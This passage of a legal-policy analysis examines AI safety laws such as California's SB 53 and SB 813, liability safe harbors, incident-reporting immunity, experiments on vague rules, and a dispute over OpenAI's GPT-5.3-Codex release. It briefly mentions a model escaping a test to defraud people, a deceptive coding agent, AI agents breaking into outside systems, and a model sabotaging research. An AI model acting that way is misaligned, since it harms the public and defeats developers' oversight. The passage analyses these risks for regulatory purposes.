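Weil objects that this puts too much weight on whether an AI company's judgment was reasonable. Nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so a model could be dangerous in a way no developer could have foreseen, and the state could not prove that the developer had been unreasonable. Weil would make developers pay for the harm their models cause regardless of fault, so that they focus on making models safe and not just on avoiding proof that they fell short.

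This criticism would be strong if the exemption had replaced liability, but it excused only violations of the act, and victims could still have sued for negligence. The exemption was also narrower than the reasonable-reading defense, because a developer that privately suspected its model was dangerous could not have claimed the exemption in good faith. Its greater weakness is that developers would have judged their own models when tests for dangerous capabilities were immature, and a clean result from a weak test can look like a reasonable basis for an exemption.

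Good-faith protection can also be very narrow. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, would not hold a company in breach for trivial or technical defects if it had substantially complied with its first publication deadlines and corrected the defects within 30 days of discovering them. Such a clause would have addressed California business groups' complaint about penalties for paperwork errors without excusing anything that matters for safety.

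### Private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more ambitious safe harbor, in which a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one body, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort for harm caused by someone else's misuse of its models.

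A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. So would one whose model escaped from a test and started defrauding people, because that is not misuse by a customer. Developers would still have duties under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws.

Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform technology like electricity or the telephone. Nobody sues the phone company when a caller commits fraud, and intelligence has so many uses that almost any harm might count as foreseeable. Relying on tort law would also let juries with no expertise write the first real standards, in whatever order accidents happened to arise. But the comparison with the phone company is weaker for the worst risks, because a developer can test whether its model helps people make biological weapons and train it to refuse, while a phone company can't easily tell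 which calls are fraudulent.

Ball also offers weaker versions. The protection could stop above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, and companies would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for larger disasters. Or the presumption could replace the safe harbor, though Ball expects some companies would then decline to take part.

The first version of California's SB 813 offered an even broader safe harbor, making certification by a private body a defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) pointed out that this would protect companies using a certified product as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and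 one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the developer.

The committee also saw a conflict of interest. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of bodies to qualify. Certifiers competing for clients would have had a reason to lower their standards. The Attorney General could not have changed a certifier's plan and would have learned about the certifier's independence mainly from its audit of itself.

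After these criticisms, the author replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that certified developers had taken due care. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Fathom was planning another version with a different kind of legal protection. The text that became law in September 2026 contains hardly any legal protection. It makes an audit performed under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Audits are voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to decide who qualifies to perform them.

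The final rule is close to what the bill's opponents said courts could already do. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that companies did not need a special defense because they could always cite compliance with good standards as evidence of care. California has therefore kept the certifiers but dropped nearly all of the legal protection that companies would have received in exchange for certification.

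Other lawmakers have separated auditing from protection in different ways. Illinois made audits mandatory (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so it had no need to reward them. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program, according to Fathom. Virginia ordered a study of the idea (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*). A federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to be audited twice a year and would shield the auditors, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Auditors might refuse to examine frontier models if one missed danger could bankrupt them, but an auditor that victims can't sue has less reason to examine them carefully.

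### Immunity for reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes the names before sharing them. If the FAA later finds that a reporter broke a rule, it records the violation but imposes no fine or suspension, provided that:

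- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident
- the violation did not show that the person was unqualified
- the FAA had found no violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person filed the report within ten days.

People who design AI incident reporting often propose copying this model. SB 53 offers developers much less protection. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the act doesn't bar the Attorney General from using a report as evidence of another violation, and officials may pass reports to the federal government. The reporting form must also include the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer that reports a deceptive model without being sure it has to would therefore need to explain why the episode meets the definition, and that explanation would be useful to a victim's lawyer.

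Immunity could change whether a developer reports an incident. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a report would reveal that the developer had broken its safety framework. The developer expects a $1 million penalty for that breach if it reports. If it stays silent, it expects a 20% chance that the state will find out and collect $2 million for the breach and the failure to report. Silence costs $400,000 on average, so the developer doesn't report. If reporting gave it immunity for the breach, reporting would cost less than silence. But if the report would also delay a product and cost the developer $5 million in sales, immunity from the $1 million penalty would not change its decision.

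The aviation system also depends on conditions that frontier AI lacks. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone who reads about a deceptive coding agent could probably guess which of a few companies built it. The FAA's waiver protects individuals who made honest mistakes and excludes accidents, so an equivalent for AI would suit near misses best. SB 53 is also least clear about near misses. With a waiver limited to them, the state would give up few penalties it was likely to collect and would learn of incidents it has little chance of discovering on its own.

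### Where developers would stop

The earlier example shows how the placement of a safe harbor matters. When the legal limit could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and liability did not require fault, the developer chose a risk of 5.49, slightly above the ideal of 5, and expected a payoff of 31.6.

Suppose the legislature grants immunity to any developer whose risk is at or below some level h. Within this safe harbor, the developer gains more by taking more risk, so it chooses exactly h and keeps its whole gain, 10h − h²/2. It does this only if that gain exceeds the 31.6 it can get outside the harbor, which requires h to be above about 3.93. The developer ignores the harbor if h is lower than that, and otherwise treats h as the standard.

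Weaker protection works differently. For example, staying within the harbor might only halve expected damages, either because victims overcome a presumption half the time or because the court halves the award.

| Edge of the harbor | Risk chosen with immunity | Net social value | Risk chosen with damages halved | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harbor | 5.49 | 24.8 | 5.49 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 5.49 | 24.8 | 5.49 | 24.8 |
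| 4 | 4 | 24.0 | 5.49 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 25.0 | 5 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 16.0 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 22.2 |

If the legislature sets the safe harbor's limit correctly, immunity gives the same result as a presumption or leniency. If it sets the limit too high, immunity does far more damage, because a developer that still expects to pay half the damages has its own reason to stop sooner. Legislators who don't know where the limit belongs should therefore prefer a presumption or leniency. California's lawmakers moved in this direction on SB 813.

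In the table's example, a perfect harbor raises net social value only from 24.8 to 25, while the developer's payoff rises from 31.6 to 37.5. Most of that gain comes at the expense of victims, whose expected harm after damages rises from about 6.8 to 12.5.

A harbor does more good when liability is weak. If courts find out about the harm only half the time, a developer without a harbor chooses 6.67, for a net value of 22.2. A harbor at 5 lowers the developer's choice to 5 and raises the net value to 25. But the developer will use the harbor only if its edge is above about 4.91, so the legislature has very little room between a harbor nobody uses and one that allows too much.

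A safe harbor would not attract a developer that the reasonable-reading defense already protects, because that developer can go to 10 and pay nothing. A legislature that wants companies to use a safe harbor would have to deny the defense to those that stay outside it.

### How safe harbors fail

A safe harbor defined in vague terms recreates the original problem. Suppose the developer knows only that a court will put the edge of the harbor somewhere between 3 and 7, independently of where it puts the legal limit. The developer then chooses about 5.40, almost the same as with no harbor. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised a similar objection to SB 813. Courts must treat an audit as relevant if it followed an "identified" standard, but the act doesn't specify who identifies standards, by what procedure, or how a court should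 match a standard to the harm in a case.

The alliance also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, because a company without one would look careless in court. It asked for a clause saying that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted text has no clause quite like that, but it does provide that failing to follow a standard identified under the act can't be the sole basis for liability. A company's fear of looking careless isn't obviously a fault in the law, though, since the same fear leads companies to adopt good practices under ordinary negligence law.

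Paper compliance, in which a company can earn protection by producing documents that nobody compares with what it does, is a worse failure. If nobody checks x, the developer can write whatever it likes and go to 10, as it does under the reasonable-reading defense. Illinois's failed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from suits over disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, came close to this. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would have met the bill's publication requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. On that wording, the agreement would have earned the protection even if the developer broke it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a markedly weak approach to catastrophe. Anthropic supported a rival bill with incident reporting and liability for harm to children.

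A company can also pass a genuine check and then stop paying attention to safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted that certified developers would take a "check-the-box" approach because they would gain nothing by exceeding the minimum. In the numerical example, a developer with immunity likewise never chooses a risk level below the edge of the safe harbor. The committee also warned that companies using a certified product would avoid examining its dangers so that nobody could show they had caused harm on purpose.

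Companies often help write the standards that protect them. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Industry groups had complained that earlier versions left them out, and the complaint was reasonable, because few people outside these companies know how to test frontier models. But the companies benefit from looser standards. Moving the edge of the safe harbor from 5 to 8 gives the hypothetical developer another 10.5 and increases other people's losses by 19.5.

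Ball suggests several safeguards against this, including divestment requirements, a ban on recent industry employees sitting on certifiers' boards, and a limit on the share of staff with industry experience. The government could discourage certifiers from competing to be lenient by revoking a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every company it had certified.

The threat to revoke a certifier's license works only if companies expect the government to carry it out. Suppose one certifier sets the edge of its safe harbor at 5 and another at 8. The developer gains 10.5 by choosing the lenient one, but if that certifier loses its license before victims sue, the developer faces expected damages of 25.6. It will choose the strict certifier only if it thinks the chance of revocation is above about 41%. A government might hesitate to strip protection from several leading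 AI companies because one of them had an accident. If revocation affected only future harm, the companies could move to another certifier.

### Evidence from medicine

Most of these arguments are theoretical, but researchers have measured how doctors respond to liability standards. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) studied American states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national practice. After the change, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. Frakes found no sign that patients became healthier or sicker.

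This was a change in the standard of care, not a safe harbor, but it supports the prediction that people move toward the standard the law applies to them. It also fits the warning that a standard can change behavior without improving safety if it is no better than the practice it replaces.

In *Greatest Impact Of Safe Harbor Rule May Be To Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid By Physicians* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and asked what would have happened if a safe harbor had protected doctors who followed clinical guidelines. The result would have changed in the doctors' favor in only about 1% of claims. The researchers expected a safe harbor to help more by encouraging doctors to follow good guidelines.

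The Oregon estimate covers past claims, so it doesn't measure how the protection would have changed doctors' behavior. It suggests that a safe harbor based on specific, well-tested practices would reduce victims' compensation only slightly. Medicine can draw on decades of clinical trials to write guidelines for such practices, but AI developers and regulators are still working out which tests reveal a dangerous model.

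## What experiments and studies of firms show

Calfee and Craswell's model predicts that people leave a safety margin when a legal limit is slightly vague and risk exceeding it when it is very vague. *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested this in a laboratory. Participants chose how far to take an activity, and the experimenters changed how widely the legal limit could vary.

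When the limit varied a little, participants chose less of the activity than a clear, well-placed limit would call for, but when it varied more, they chose too much. Compliant choices gradually became rarer as the limit became less predictable. Raskolnikov's simulations had shown a similar decline.

In the experiment, even the smallest amount of variation also made individual choices erratic, so the limit no longer coordinated what people did. The models don't predict this, because in them identical firms that face the same odds all make the same choice.

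That scatter could do more damage than a shift in the average. In the invented example from earlier sections, a developer at the ideal level of risk, 5, produces a net social value of 25. If every developer drifted to 5.49, the value would fall only to 24.8. If half chose 3 and half chose 7, the average risk would still be 5, but the value would fall to 21. One developer's caution does not make up for another's risk-taking, because harm grows faster than risk does.

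The experiment supports the theory in general terms, but it does not show whether today's AI laws are vague enough to lead developers to gamble. The researchers set the variation themselves, and nobody knows how vague those laws are.

### An excuse to go early

People may also use an unclear rule as an excuse, even when they face no penalty. In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) tested this with 3,226 Americans recruited online. In the main task, 1,620 of them moved a circle across a screen to a finish line, with a red traffic light on the way. Each started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second. The instructions said "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green", and participants knew that nobody would punish them for breaking it.

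The circle reached the light after 2 seconds, and the light turned green after 12, so obeying cost 10 points, or 50 pence. For half the participants the light turned yellow after 9 seconds. An animation had shown them the sequence of colors in advance.

The share of participants who waited for green was 58% without the yellow light and 39% with it. The share who drove straight through the red light stayed the same, so the whole difference came from people who waited through the red and then moved on yellow, saving three seconds worth 15 pence. About a third of those who would otherwise have waited for green moved on yellow instead.

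The wording of this rule was clear, and people who moved on yellow instead of waiting for green broke it. American traffic lights don't turn yellow between red and green, which may have confused some participants, but anyone who wanted to follow the instruction could see what it required. The experiment therefore measures how people behave when a strict reading is easy to find and a looser one is easy to excuse. Many AI safety duties are vaguer, so a developer that reads one narrowly may turn out to be right.

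Other people partly accepted the excuse. Molleman and colleagues asked the remaining 1,606 participants to rate how socially appropriate each action was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate), and paid them extra for matching the rating of another randomly chosen participant. Moving after 9 seconds scored 1.81 when the light was still red and 2.49 when it had turned yellow. Moving as soon as the circle reached the red light got low ratings in every version.

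The raters also guessed how many people had obeyed. They expected the yellow light to cut compliance by 7 percentage points, from 55% to 48%, but the actual drop was 19 points. A lawmaker relying on common sense might likewise underestimate how much a loose phrase would weaken a rule.

### Bad examples

In some versions of the traffic-light task, a second circle on the screen replayed an earlier participant's movements while people made their own choice. When the rule was clear, the example changed how many people waited for green:

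| What the earlier participant did | Share who waited for green |
|---|---|
| No example shown | 58% |
| Waited for green | 64% |
| Moved as soon as the circle reached the red light | 47% |
| Moved after 9 seconds, still on red | 39% |

Seeing someone follow the rule increased compliance only slightly. Seeing someone wait a while and then give up reduced compliance more than seeing someone ignore the rule from the start, perhaps because the first looks like an ordinary person losing patience and the second looks like a cheat.

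The yellow light and the example of someone moving after 9 seconds each lowered compliance to about 39%, and combining them made almost no further difference. Molleman and colleagues suggest that some people comply until they find a justification for not complying, and that a second justification has no added effect. Others followed the rule regardless. Even with the yellow light and an example of someone driving straight through the red, 31% waited for green.

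In the experiment, a clear rule with a visible violator produced the same compliance as an unclear rule with no example. If companies behaved like this, making a rule clearer would achieve little while they could see a competitor breaking it without consequences.

In *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) ran experiments comparing precise rules with vague standards. When participants knew nothing about how other people behaved, rules and standards produced similar levels of compliance. Differences appeared once participants learned about the social norm, and a norm of breaking the law had a much larger effect than a norm of obeying it. In a second study, vagueness interacted with self-interest in a comparable way.

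These results help explain why vague wording might look harmless at first. A standard may work about as well as a rule until people see how others treat it. The drift Raskolnikov describes in tax practice, where each unchallenged deal makes the next lawyer a little bolder, depends on the same kind of information about how others behave.

### Doubt about the rule and doubt about the penalty

Economists usually treat every reason a violator might escape punishment the same way. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $100,000. If there is a 50% chance that nobody notices it, the expected fine is $50,000. If the state is certain to notice but there is a 50% chance that a court will read the law leniently, the expected fine is also $50,000. A company that cares only about money should respond to both risks in the same way.

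In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of one hypothetical scenario. The expected penalty was the same in each version, but the reason for the uncertainty varied. Students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise than when it was clear but enforced inconsistently.

Students may not act as they say they would in an imaginary case, but the result fits the traffic-light experiment. Someone who breaks a clear law and hopes to escape notice knows that they are breaking it, while someone who relies on an imprecise law can believe that they aren't. This gives a lawmaker who can make only one improvement some reason to fix the wording first. For reporting duties, the models discussed earlier support improving detection first, because a company with almost no chance of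 being caught has little to fear from even the clearest rule.

Uncertainty about the size of the penalty seems to have the opposite effect. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* (2020) reports an experiment that gave each of 424 students at the University of California, San Diego, a card numbered from 1 to 5 and paid them $2 times the number they reported. Except in a group with no checks, each student had a 20% chance of being audited, with a fine for lying.

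One group knew that the fine was $5. Another knew that it was $3 or $7, with equal chances. A third group was told only that the fine was at least $3, and a fourth only that it was at most $7, though both actually faced a fine of $3 or $7 with equal chances. The average fine was $5 in every group with audits, and students earned more on average by lying, whichever card they held. For example, a student with a 4 earned $8 by telling the truth and could expect an average of $9 by reporting a 5.

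The two vague descriptions deterred lying better than the two exact ones, and "at least $3" deterred it as well as or better than "at most $7", depending on the measure. In a follow-up, the experimenters asked students what fine they expected for themselves and what fine other liars had paid on average. Most expected to pay more than they thought others had paid. How much they lied depended on the fine they expected for themselves and had little to do with their estimate of what others paid.

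The AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU all state maximum fines, the less effective of the two vague descriptions. Some of their vagueness may still deter violations. California's SB 53 does not specify how to count violations when a breach lasts for weeks, and an executive as pessimistic as these students would assume the highest count. A company that weighed the possible counts by their likelihood would assume something in between, and the vagueness would not deter it any further.

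### Doubt about getting caught

Drivers usually know the speed limit but not whether the police will stop them. Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, surveyed 1,147 American drivers, who watched three videos of a car speeding on a highway with a 70 mph limit. The car was being passed by other traffic, keeping pace with it, or passing it. Each driver saw the car going at 76, 82 or 86 mph and read that police patrols in the area had increased or been cut.

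After each video, the drivers estimated their chance of getting a ticket, rated their confidence in that estimate on a six-point scale, and gave the chance that they would drive at least that fast themselves. The average estimated risk of a ticket ranged from 26% for a car going 76 and being passed to 56% for a car going 86 and passing others.

Drivers were less willing to speed when they felt less sure about the risk. The stated chance of speeding fell by about 2.5 percentage points with each step toward "very unsure" and by about 2.9 points with a 10-point increase in the estimated risk of a ticket. Barnum and Nagin didn't assign drivers to feel sure or unsure, so the link with uncertainty is a correlation, but they compared each driver's answers across the three videos, which rules out fixed differences between drivers as an explanation.

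The effect depended on how likely a ticket seemed. Uncertainty deters people who expect to get away with something and encourages those who expect to be caught. Suppose a driver will speed as long as the risk of a ticket is below 30%. If he thinks the risk is about 10% but isn't sure, he may slow down because it could be 35%. If he thinks it is about 60% but isn't sure, he may speed because it could be 25%.

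Among drivers who put the risk at 18% or less, each step of doubt lowered the stated chance of speeding by 3.4 points. Among drivers with higher estimates, Barnum and Nagin's coefficients show a reduction of only about 0.9 points per step, which is almost no effect, although they describe the effect as reversed. An older laboratory study of tax evasion by Casey and Scholz, which Barnum and Nagin summarize, did find a reversal. Doubt about detection reduced evasion when the chance of getting caught was around 10% and increased it when the chance was around 90%. Other research has found no separate effect of doubt.

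A developer deciding whether to report an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed probably resembles a driver who expects no ticket. Unpredictable audits might make the developer more careful. That supports Baker and Raskolnikov's approach, in which an agency is open about the law but secretive about its inspections. The drivers' answers don't support making the law vaguer, because none of them doubted what the speed limit was.

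### Following instructions without looking further

People who have a clear rule may stop thinking about the harm it was meant to prevent, a drawback that compliance figures don't measure.

Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, tested an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. According to Raz, a person who accepts a law as legitimate follows it instead of weighing the pros and cons, because the authority is supposed to have weighed them already. An economist would expect people to treat the law as one more consideration to weigh.

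In a 2017 online experiment, 784 Americans each chose between option A, which paid them 60 cents, and option B, which paid them 50 cents. One option also paid a stranger 10 cents and the other paid the stranger 50 cents, with equal odds of either arrangement. Before choosing, participants could find out which option paid the stranger more. This was free for some participants and cost others one cent.

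Without any instruction, 32% of participants looked. When the experimenters asked participants to choose A, 25% looked, and the share was the same when they asked them to choose B. The request did not mention looking, and participants knew they were free to ignore it.

Many participants followed the experimenters' request even when it cost them money. Among those who didn't look, 86% chose the more profitable A when they had no instruction, but only about 35% did when the experimenters had asked for B. Among those who looked and learned that B would hurt both the stranger and themselves, about a fifth still chose B after the request, compared with about 3% without one.

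The drop in looking was modest and only just statistically significant. The experiment was also too small to show reliably that the two requests had the same effect. A request from an experimenter is a poor substitute for a law, though Hoeft and colleagues argue that real laws would have a stronger effect because they carry more authority.

A safety framework could lead AI developers to stop investigating too early. If a framework commits the developer to a safeguard above a certain test score, a team whose model scores just below it may not ask whether the model is dangerous in some way the test doesn't cover. A vaguer duty to take reasonable care leaves that question open. But two-thirds of participants who were given no instruction didn't look either, so a vague duty doesn't guarantee that a team will investigate.

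Charging one cent for the information cut the share of people who looked at it from 37% to 18%, a larger effect than the instruction had. A company that requires engineers to fill in a long form before investigating a strange result may therefore learn much less than one that makes investigation easy.

The type of liability may affect people's sense of obligation too. *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which participants chose between actions that benefited them but could cause losses to strangers. Some faced no law, some strict liability for the harm, and others a negligence rule that made them pay only when the action did more harm than good. The experimenters enforced the rules fully for some participants and weakly for others.

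Both liability rules made participants more considerate of the strangers, and strict liability appeared to have the larger effect. That is surprising, because someone who cared only about their average earnings would act the same way under both rules. They would avoid an action that brings them $5 and causes $8 of harm, because they would owe $8 under either rule. They would take an action that brings them $8 and causes $5 of harm, because they would keep $3 under strict liability and all $8 under negligence. Perhaps people take the negligence rule, but not strict liability, to mean that some harm is acceptable. The rules in this experiment were clear, so it does not show what happens when people can argue about what negligence means.

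### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree about whether uncertainty makes people more careful, partly because participants were uncertain about different things.

| Task | What was uncertain | Effect of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an activity under a legal limit | Where the limit lay | Too much caution at first, then too little |
| Waiting at a traffic light | Whether the rule still applied on yellow | Less compliance |
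| Imagining a legal decision | What the law required | Less compliance than when enforcement was uncertain |
| Reporting a card number | The size of the fine | Less lying |
| Watching speeding videos | The chance of a ticket | Less willingness to speed, mainly when the risk seemed low |

People who lied in the card task and drivers who sped knew the rule, so uncertainty could make them worry about the penalty but could not give them an excuse. Participants at the traffic light faced no penalty, so uncertainty could only give them an excuse. A developer with an unclear safety duty usually has both a reason to worry and an excuse.

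The fault standard affects which of these effects is stronger. Under the reasonable-reading defense, a company that stays within the range of defensible readings faces no penalty, like the participants at the traffic light. Under strict liability, which probably applies to most duties in SB 53, an excuse doesn't reduce the penalty, so uncertainty should work more as it did in the card task. But a sincere excuse can still ease an executive's conscience. The people who moved on yellow gained 15 pence, which suggests that many of them had been held back mainly by their own reluctance to break the rule.

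The effect of vagueness also depends on the kind of rule. A speed limit lets drivers choose any speed below it, while a request to choose option B tells people exactly what to do. People can respond to a vague limit by leaving a wider margin, as participants did in the Jena experiment when the limit varied slightly. If an instruction is vague, people who want to follow it no longer know how, and there may be no safe margin to leave. A developer can respond to a vague limit on risk by adding safeguards. Under a vague reporting duty, the developer can be cautious only by reporting more incidents, and a sincere safety team may have no idea how many the regulator wants.

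### From participants to companies

Most of these participants made one decision, alone, for small sums, whereas frontier AI developers decide repeatedly, through committees and with lawyers, with a great deal of money at stake.

Lawyers probably make companies more likely to use ambiguity as an excuse. In the traffic light experiment, participants needed an experimenter to turn the light yellow. A company can pay lawyers to look for a similar ambiguity in any rule, and the more compliance costs, the more that search is worth. But lawyers can also make a company more careful, by warning executives about a duty they hadn't noticed or by refusing to approve a weak reading. Lawyers probably reduce the effect of vague penalties in particular, because they can estimate a likely fine more calmly than a student who assumes the worst.

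Baker and Raskolnikov expect added vagueness to change a calculating company's behavior only slightly, but participants in the traffic-light experiment reacted to it far more sharply. Companies include both people who calculate and people who need excuses, so their response probably falls somewhere in between.

How a company makes decisions could matter more than how clear the rule is. For example, suppose three people at a company vote independently on each compliance decision, and each is as likely to comply as the participants at the traffic light.

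| How the company decides | Complies, clear rule | Complies, unclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 58% | 39% |
| Majority vote | 62% | 34% |
| Any one person can insist on complying | 93% | 77% |
| All three must agree to comply | 20% | 6% |

Majority voting exaggerates the effect of the unclear rule, and letting any one member insist on complying more than offsets that effect. Real committee members influence each other, so the differences would be smaller, especially if a senior executive speaks first. Still, the example shows why it matters whether a safety team can require a report or only recommend one.

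Companies can copy their competitors' conduct only when they can see it. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, so a company can see when a rival weakens a promise. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so rivals can't easily tell who is reporting. If bad examples spread among companies as they did in the traffic-light experiment, they should spread fastest in published frameworks and release decisions. Companies also face more pressure to follow a bad example, because participants in the experiment lost nothing when someone else moved early, whereas a developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

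Repeated dealings with a regulator should make companies more careful than anonymous participants in experiments. Molleman and colleagues point out that being watched might discourage people from exploiting an unclear rule, because doing so would damage their reputation. A developer that relies on a strained reading today may need the same officials to accept its next safety report. But a company that expects to deal with a regulator for years also has a stronger reason to establish a lenient reading early, since it will benefit every time the rule applies.

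The risk of harming strangers might also change behavior. Nobody lost anything when a participant moved on yellow, but a catastrophe could kill thousands of people. That should make engineers and executives more careful if they believe the danger is real. It will do less if responsibility is spread so widely that nobody feels it. Hoeft and colleagues cite research in which people behaved more selfishly when it was unclear who had caused the harm.

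The Eli Lilly and SuperValu cases show that companies with good lawyers do adopt narrow readings that save them money. But court records make these readings look more common than they are, because companies that read the same rules broadly gave nobody a reason to sue.

Frakes's study of doctors is better evidence because it compared states before and after the legal standard changed. The Halo (2016) and SuperValu (2023) decisions changed the fault standard for companies, so researchers could compare the same companies' conduct before and after each decision.

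The results would be hard to interpret. If companies commissioned more patent opinions after Halo, they might have been checking more carefully or buying evidence of good faith. Fewer whistleblower suits after SuperValu could mean that companies had become more honest, or that they had stopped writing down their doubts. Researchers cannot see the legal advice that would distinguish these explanations, because it is privileged. To study a reporting duty, they would also have to find the incidents that companies never reported.

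## How developers read unclear duties in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that critics say the company's own safety framework required. Over the following months, AI agents from several companies got into outside systems, and each company had to decide whether the law required it to report the incident. In both situations, developers chose between a narrow and a broad reading of their duties, and they had far more at stake than participants in experiments do.

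### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for its models and the safeguards that go with them. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, OpenAI treated a newly launched model as High in this category for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

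Most of the safeguards at launch were meant to stop customers from misusing the model. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and asked some users to verify their identity. The dispute is about the risk that the model itself might misbehave while OpenAI's own staff use it, for example by sabotaging research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards against such behavior in models with High cyber capability. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

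Far down in the system card, OpenAI had disclosed that it "recently realized" the framework's wording "is ambiguous, and could give the impression" that any internal use of a High-capability model triggers the safeguards. Its "intended meaning" was that they apply only when High cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, so on its narrow reading the framework required no further safeguards.

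An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be blaming the criteria instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. He had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first.

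On the broad reading, OpenAI probably broke its framework. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring did not protect against harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use, a document showing that its safeguards are sufficient.

Even on the narrow reading, OpenAI had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this and no settled threshold, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. Some evidence in the system card supports its conclusion, since the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios it was given by an outside evaluator, Irregular. But the model also completed 80% of the scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed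 out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI couldn't rule out that its model had High cyber capability, so it assumed the model did. It couldn't measure long-range autonomy well either, but it concluded that the model lacked it. The evidence on the two capabilities may have differed, since the model had passed every cyber threshold the company set. Still, a developer equally cautious about both would have applied the disputed safeguards.

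### The release under each legal test

SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework does not depend on fault, so OpenAI's sincerity would matter little. It would lose if a court adopted the broad reading, or if the court adopted the narrow one but found that the model had long-range autonomy. If, for illustration, each reading were equally likely to prevail and there were a 20% chance that a court would find enough autonomy, OpenAI's chance of losing would be 60%.

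| Test | What would decide the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault liability | What the framework required and what the model could do | Penalty if OpenAI is wrong on either point |
| Reasonable-reading defense | Whether the narrow reading has a basis in the text | No penalty if a judge agrees that the wording is unclear |
| Actual-belief test | What OpenAI's staff thought before the release | No penalty unless they saw a serious risk that the broad reading was right |
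| SB 53's good-faith clause | Whether its public statements were sincere and reasonable | Protects the statements but not the release |

SB 53 does not include the reasonable-reading defense or the actual-belief test. They could matter in a suit under another statute, for example if a federal agency had bought the model on a promise that OpenAI follows its framework.

Under the reasonable-reading defense, a judge would decide whether the text is ambiguous, so Encode's and OpenAI's opinions on that would carry little weight. OpenAI would also have an advantage because no court or agency had ruled on the wording, so no authority had warned it against the narrow reading.

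Under the actual-belief test, the phrase "recently realized" helps OpenAI for the early period because it suggests that staff had not noticed the problem when they wrote the framework. Once they noticed, they knew that others could take the text to require more. But the test requires awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and staff could have known that others might read the text that way without thinking a court probably would. Emails and drafts from the weeks before February 5 would show what staff believed better than anything OpenAI has published.

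The good-faith clause probably covers the note in the system card, because it is hard to accuse a company of misleading the public about an unclear promise when it has said publicly how it interprets that promise. The spokesperson's statement of confidence is riskier because it was an unqualified claim of compliance, and it would lose protection if the company's lawyers privately had serious doubts.

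### Can a company benefit from its own ambiguity?

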